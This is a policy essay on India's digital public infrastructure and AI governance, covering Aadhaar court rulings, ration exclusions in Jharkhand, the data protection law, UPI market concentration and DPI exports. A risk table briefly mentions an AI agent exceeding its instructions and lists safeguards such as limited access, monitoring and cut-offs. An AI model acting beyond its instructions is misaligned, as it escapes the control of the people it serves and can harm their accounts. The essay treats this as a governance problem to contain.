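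The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Gupta's wish to keep Chinese technology out of India's systems. But it does rather well on his main test of sovereignty, which is whether critical services would keep running if foreign ones stopped, because the queries stay in India and the model would keep working. India would still need foreign laboratories for the next version of the model and foreign companies for the chips.

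An open, common interface lets a ministry change models without rebuilding its service, much as a UPI user can change apps. But this helps only if more than one company makes a model that can do the job.

The dispute therefore depends on how many important uses need the best model. Nilekani's approach looks right for translation or farming advice, where several models will do. Raghavan's worry is more convincing for coding, cybersecurity and the design of biological molecules. He says small models cannot handle these tasks, and Sarvam is planning a model with a trillion parameters for them. India probably cannot afford to compete in these areas. Private investors in the United States put $109 billion into AI in 2024 (Vota, 2026, *Why India's Digital Public Infrastructure Will Democratize AI Usage*), about a hundred times the mission's five-year budget.

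### When the model gets it wrong

Suppose the cloth trader from Jaipur consents to share her bank statement and the lender's AI model turns her down. Perhaps the lender trained the model mostly on salaried borrowers, so it misreads her seasonal income. DEPA has worked as intended, because only the right lender received the statement and the trader has a record of her consent. But she can't learn from that record why the model rejected her or whether it rejects other traders unfairly.

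The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recognise this limit. They discuss a version of DEPA for AI training that would help protect personal data as it enters a model and let auditors check how developers used it. They warn that the privacy techniques can make the model perform worse and that the design has "a limited role to play" in governing a model's effects after training. They also call for bias audits, explanations and rules for sensitive sectors.

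Consent has another limit when data is used to train a model. Gateway House points out that when a company relies on consent, Indian data protection law ties that consent to a specified purpose. If the trader shares her statement for a loan decision, she has not agreed to let the lender train a model on it.

Access rules are more useful when an AI system acts on someone's behalf. If every payment needs the customer's PIN, a faulty shopping assistant without the PIN cannot empty her account, whatever its model outputs. The table compares several risks on this basis.

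| Risk | What consent and access rules can do | What else is needed | What the guidelines offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on personal data without permission | Block or record the transfer | Penalties for misuse of copies | Existing data protection law, and possibly DEPA for training |
| A model treats some borrowers unfairly | Very little | Tests on different groups, reasons and appeals | Recommended audits and complaint channels |
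| A health chatbot gives dangerous advice | Decide which services may connect | Testing before and after release, and liability | Proposed graded liability and a national database of incidents |
| Someone makes a fake video | Very little | Labels, takedowns and criminal law | Existing law, and experts to develop standards |
| An AI agent exceeds its instructions | Limit the accounts and tools it can reach | Monitoring and a means of stopping it | Human review, automatic cut-offs and audit trails |

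Most entries in the last column are recommendations. The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It preferred voluntary measures, some of which regulators might later make compulsory. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that the guidelines create no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Existing regulators enforce existing laws, so the trader's complaint would fall mainly to the RBI. Fake videos are an exception, because the government issued binding rules on AI-generated content in 2026.

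Liability is especially unsettled. India's Information Technology Act protects companies that merely carry other people's content. The committee thinks this protection would not cover many systems that generate or alter content, and it wants parliament to clarify this. It favours liability in proportion to a company's role, the risk and the care the company took. It also notes an RBI committee's call for tolerance of first-time errors in finance. Such tolerance might encourage lenders to experiment but would do little to help the first people they wrongly refuse. The official summary in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that responsibility among developers, deployers and users remains unclear.

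The committee also hopes to build "auditability by design" into AI, as it believes India has done with UPI and Aadhaar. Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026) dispute this precedent in *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*. They examined six Indian systems, including UPI and the account aggregators, and found that the core infrastructure "remains a black box".

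Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, suggests that the government use its power as one of the country's largest buyers of AI. It could refuse to buy a system until independent testers had shown that it was safe and worked in the relevant Indian languages, and it could require monitoring afterwards. This approach could work without a new AI law and could cover foreign models as well as Indian ones. These conditions would not apply to a private lender unless the RBI imposed similar ones.

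The tests are not ready. Aneja cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models. Many smaller languages have no test datasets, and questions translated from English don't reflect how people speak. India would have to pay for better tests before it could sensibly make passing them a condition of purchase.

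## Whether the model protects citizens and gives other countries a real alternative

India's safeguards for AI are mostly still recommendations, but Aadhaar and UPI have been running long enough to test Gupta's claim that India's approach avoids both American-style corporate control and Chinese-style state control. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number in 2010, and UPI opened in 2016. Complaints about the state mostly concern Aadhaar, and complaints about companies mostly concern UPI.

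### The Supreme Court on Aadhaar

Parliament passed a law for Aadhaar only in 2016, after about a billion people had enrolled. Opponents told the Supreme Court that a single biometric register would let the state track people, and that the poor could not refuse to join it. In August 2017 nine judges unanimously declared privacy a fundamental right. In September 2018 five judges applied that ruling to the Aadhaar Act.

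Four of the five judges upheld the Act. They found that UIDAI collects little information and does not learn why someone is authenticating, and that getting welfare to the right people justified the intrusion. The government could therefore keep demanding Aadhaar for subsidies and income-tax returns. But the judges struck down the provision that let private companies use the system and the rules that made people link Aadhaar to their bank accounts and phone numbers. They also cut how long UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. They relied on the government's assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because authentication failed. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block.

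Defenders of the Indian model see the litigation as the best evidence that it differs from China's. Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, calls Indian technology policy messier and slower than the authoritarian kind but more responsive to pressure, and he cites the 2017 ruling as a case of judges overruling the executive. That example is fair, but his claim that the ruling shaped the design of Aadhaar is harder to accept, because UIDAI had already built the system and enrolled most of the country. The judges could restrict how people used the register, but they could no longer decide whether India should have one.

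The government has since loosened some of the restrictions. A 2019 amendment let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar for customers who volunteer it, and rules issued in January 2025 allowed more private companies to apply for access. *DPI*, by the digital rights group Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), argues that Aadhaar has in practice become compulsory for food rations, bank accounts and school enrolment, despite the judgment. The court expressly allowed the requirement for rations but ruled it out for bank accounts and school enrolment.

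### Rations and bank accounts

The best test of the government's assurance comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state government as it introduced fingerprint checks at the shops that distribute subsidised grain. The state chose at random which of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries in total, would go first, so the economists could compare sub-districts that had the checks with those still waiting.

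The checks alone did not measurably reduce theft, and they made collecting grain slightly harder for the average household. Just under a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, and those households received about 10% less grain by value.

Theft fell in 2017, when the state began using the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should have left and deducting that amount from the next delivery. Some shopkeepers no longer had that grain, and they passed part of the cut on to their customers. The economists estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. They also traced a sample of households whose ration cards the state had cancelled and found that nearly nine in ten were real.

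An earlier trial by the same economists, *Building State Capacity* (2016), had much better results. It tested fingerprint smartcards, which predated Aadhaar's use in welfare, in 157 sub-districts of Andhra Pradesh with 19 million people. Payments from the rural jobs programme arrived faster, the share of money that went missing fell by about 40%, and the economists found no loss of access. Officials kept paying people who had no card, whereas in Jharkhand a household without a linked Aadhaar number had far fewer ways to collect its grain.

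Biometric checks can therefore reduce corruption without hurting the poor, if shopkeepers have another way to serve people when the check fails. SFLC.in also says that denied rations have led to deaths from starvation. Activists have made the same claim about particular deaths in Jharkhand, but officials dispute it. Neither trial measured mortality. Osama Manzar of the Digital Empowerment Foundation writes in The News Minute's *Centring the 'People' in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (2026) that India's systems exclude 40% to 50% of people. He gives no source for the figure, and it includes people without smartphones, connections or literacy as well as those whose fingerprints fail. He suggests a staffed place within walking distance where anyone can use the systems, which would help both groups.

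The evidence on banking is more favourable. In the World Bank's Global Findex surveys, the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 53% in 2014 to 78% in 2021 and 89% in 2024. The rise is smaller than Gupta's figures suggest but still remarkable for a country of India's size. Aadhaar explains only part of it, because the government had also told banks to open the accounts. About a third of account holders had not used their accounts in the year before the 2021 survey, so opening an account did not always change how people handled money.

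The government's savings figures are less reliable. The government has publicised an estimate that paying benefits directly saved 3.48 trillion rupees, more than half of it on food, largely by removing fake and duplicate beneficiaries. But if most of Jharkhand's cancelled cards belonged to real households, some of what the government counts as savings is food that poor people should have received.

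### A data protection law that has only partly begun

For most of this period India had no general data protection law. Xavier describes nearly six years of consultation before Parliament passed one in August 2023. Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, note that the final bill passed both houses and received presidential assent in just over a week.

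The Act allows an organisation to handle personal data only if the person consents for a stated purpose or if one of several listed exceptions applies. The organisation must secure the data, report breaches and erase data it no longer needs. People can ask to see and correct their records. The maximum penalty is 2.5 billion rupees.

These duties are not yet enforceable. The Indian government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives 14 May 2027 as the start date for the core obligations. The institutional provisions took effect in November 2025, and the rules for consent managers, which extend the account aggregator model beyond finance, followed a year later. Until May 2027, the cloth trader in Jaipur has to rely mainly on the RBI's rules to stop a lender from reusing her bank statement.

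One part of the Act that favours officials took effect immediately. It amended the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand government records, to make it easier for public bodies to withhold personal information. Transparency activists say this weakens the older law, according to the news report carried by LexisNexis (2025). The government replies that another section of the older law still allows disclosure in the public interest. That section remains in force, but it leaves more to the judgement of the official who holds the record.

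The Act gives the state broad exemptions, though not the complete exemption that press reports often describe. The government may exempt any state agency it names, on grounds that include security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. State bodies may also use existing official records to provide benefits without asking for fresh consent, and they need not erase data when someone asks. The central government appoints the board that enforces the law.

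Some exemptions are reasonable. A tax office could hardly function if evaders could withdraw their consent, and European law also makes exceptions for national security. The weakness is that the Indian government can exempt an agency without first persuading a judge or an independent regulator that the exemption is necessary. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a new challenge to the Act and scheduled it with earlier challenges for 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

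Gupta's phrase "data for development" leaves open how much the state may know about people. Xavier, who defends India's record, concedes that the country's rules for large platforms have in several respects favoured government access to data over privacy, and that India is among the countries that shut down the internet most often.

### Systems without a statute

Rajkotwala and Jadhav argue that the problem begins with the lack of a legal definition of DPI. Aadhaar has its own Act, but UPI, ONDC and Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers board by facial recognition, belong to state-backed not-for-profit companies. These companies perform public functions, but no law on DPI gives them public duties.

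This leaves NPCI free to compete with the payment apps it regulates. A committee that reported to the finance ministry in 2016 found that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. It recommended spreading the ownership and separating NPCI's regulatory work from the running of the network. Rajkotwala and Jadhav say nobody acted on the advice because nobody was required to. NPCI did move its BHIM app into a subsidiary in 2024. The RBI supervises NPCI under a 2007 law on payment systems, but the central bank's main concern is whether payments are safe, rather than whether NPCI treats its rivals fairly.

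Digi Yatra is a stronger example for their case. Its sponsors said that passengers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with the airports. In 2024, technical reporting on the original app alleged that it also sent data to Amazon servers linked to the vendor that built it. The Digi Yatra Foundation says that the app was always under its full control, and it is now fighting the vendor in the Delhi High Court over ownership of the software. No law required an independent check before launch, and millions of people had used the app before anyone questioned where the data was going.

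The new data protection law would not automatically require such a check either. Only organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries" will need annual impact assessments and audits. The government could close much of the gap by designating every operator of a large public system, without first agreeing on a definition of DPI. But it would then decide which of its own partners to inspect, whereas Rajkotwala and Jadhav want the duty to depend on what the system does.

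The Aadhaar law did not stop Jharkhand from cutting off people's rations, but it gave the Supreme Court specific provisions to strike down. That would be harder to do with a company's rulebook.

SFLC.in also complains that officials creating the systems consulted industry but not the people who depend on welfare, and that other organisations holding Aadhaar data have repeatedly leaked it. UIDAI replies that it encrypts data at enrolment and that no leak has come from its central database. Both accounts may well be true, but protecting the central database does little for someone whose details a welfare office has published. SFLC.in says that UIDAI did not have such organisations independently audited.

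IT for Change, a non-profit that works on technology and society, is more worried about what the state does for companies. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, an interview with Kalia, its researchers Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami describe India's approach as "market-first". They say the government subsidises compute for Indian firms and opens public datasets to them, but sets too few limits on how anyone may use the shared data systems for health and farming. They want a general law to protect fundamental rights in the use of AI, with new bodies to enforce it.

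Gurumurthy and Chami's criticism is the most awkward for Gupta, because he treats corporate and state control as alternatives. A government can collect data for welfare and then hand it to companies in the name of innovation, and citizens would have little say at either stage. But Gurumurthy and Chami think India is partly right to connect AI with digital public infrastructure, and they would like smaller organisations to benefit from it too.

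### Two apps with three-quarters of the payments

Two American companies, Google and Walmart, own the apps in which people start 77% of payments on UPI, India's best-known public system. PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments by number in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Walmart held about 72% of PhonePe in January, as Kaur (2026) reported for Reuters. Walmart still owned the company in late November, when it was preparing to restart a delayed stock-market listing, according to Business Standard's *PhonePe prepares to restart IPO process amid improving market conditions* (2026).

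NPCI's remedy, announced in November 2020, was to cap each outside app at 30% of payments, measured over three months. An app that reached the cap would have to stop signing up new users but could keep serving existing ones. NPCI gave the large apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to the end of 2026. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that a third, shorter extension was likely.

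PhonePe's founders say the cap is unnecessary. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that nothing prevents a rival from signing them up. His co-founder Rahul Chari points out that the apps are interchangeable. Some evidence supports them, since the combined share of PhonePe and Google Pay has fallen from 85.1% in two years without anyone enforcing the cap. Google Pay is now within two percentage points of the 30% limit. But PhonePe has lost only 2.6 points in that time, and at that rate it would not reach the limit until about 2038.

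The common standard makes it easy to leave PhonePe, but most people have no reason to, because every app reaches the same shops and payment is free on all of them. A rival has to attract customers with rewards or advertising, and it earns little from their payments. PhonePe itself lost 14.4 billion rupees in the six months to September 2025, a rate of loss that few Indian start-ups could sustain for long.

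Abolishing merchant fees, which Gupta praises for making UPI affordable, has probably helped to entrench the companies with the richest owners. NPCI was due to bring back a fee on large payments in October 2026 but postponed it until after the Diwali festival, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). The fee had not returned by the end of November. Supporters expect it to give smaller apps money to find customers, but the largest apps would presumably collect most of it, since they handle most of the payments. Randeep Surjewala, an opposition politician, would rather charge the dominant foreign companies $50 million to $100 million a year for using the network, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026).

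Foreign ownership matters less here than it would in a closed system. If Google and Walmart withdrew, Indians would still have their bank accounts and NPCI's network, and they could install another app. The first few days would be chaotic, but UPI would pass Gupta's test of sovereignty.

### What other countries have received

India had signed agreements on digital public infrastructure with 23 countries before the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to IANS's *India's DPI model emerging as key pillar of digital diplomacy* (2026). Rajkotwala and Jadhav count at least 24 by September. In August, India offered to share open-source designs with the other ten members of BRICS.

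The agreements commit governments to less than one might expect from the numbers. According to the Indian cabinet's summary, the 2023 agreement with Sierra Leone lasts three years and provides for closer cooperation and the exchange of experience and technology. Such an agreement can lead to a working system, but it does not oblige either government to build one.

UPI works in eight countries abroad, including France, Singapore and Nepal, according to the business website StartupTalky. This mostly means that Indian travellers and emigrants can pay with their own apps. It doesn't give residents of those countries a new payment system. In 2024, NPCI's international arm agreed to help the central banks of Namibia and Peru build systems like UPI, which is closer to what Gupta has in mind.

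The open-source identity platform MOSIP has gone furthest. The Philippines built its national identity system on it and had registered more than 80 million people by 2024. MOSIP has no engine of its own for checking whether a newcomer's fingerprints are already in the register, so the Philippines bought one from the French company Idemia. Card production fell tens of millions behind, and the government issued printed and digital versions to people still waiting. Even so, the country got a working register without tying itself to one company's core software, which is a gain for a government with little bargaining power.

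Ethiopia's system, Fayda, also runs on MOSIP and has World Bank finance. It had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. That year the central bank began requiring a Fayda number for new bank accounts, starting in Addis Ababa. India's Supreme Court had struck down a similar rule for Aadhaar in 2018, but Ethiopia could not adopt that judicial protection along with the software.

Countries can also follow the principle without using Indian technology. Brazil's central bank launched an instant payment system, Pix, in 2020, and most Brazilian adults soon used it. The central bank owns Pix and writes its rules, so Brazil avoids India's problem of a private company performing a public function. Pix may be the better example for a country with capable engineers and a strong central bank.

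All these systems handle identity or payments. In AI, India has so far given other countries little beyond declarations and training for officials. Eighty-eight countries endorsed the February summit's vision of "AI for all", but Gurumurthy and Chami doubt that India can yet lead an approach designed for the Global South, because it still depends on American technology companies. A government that wants a biometric register can download MOSIP and hire a contractor. One that wants an AI model for its own languages can download an open model, quite possibly a Chinese one, but it will still need chips to run it, and India is short of chips itself.
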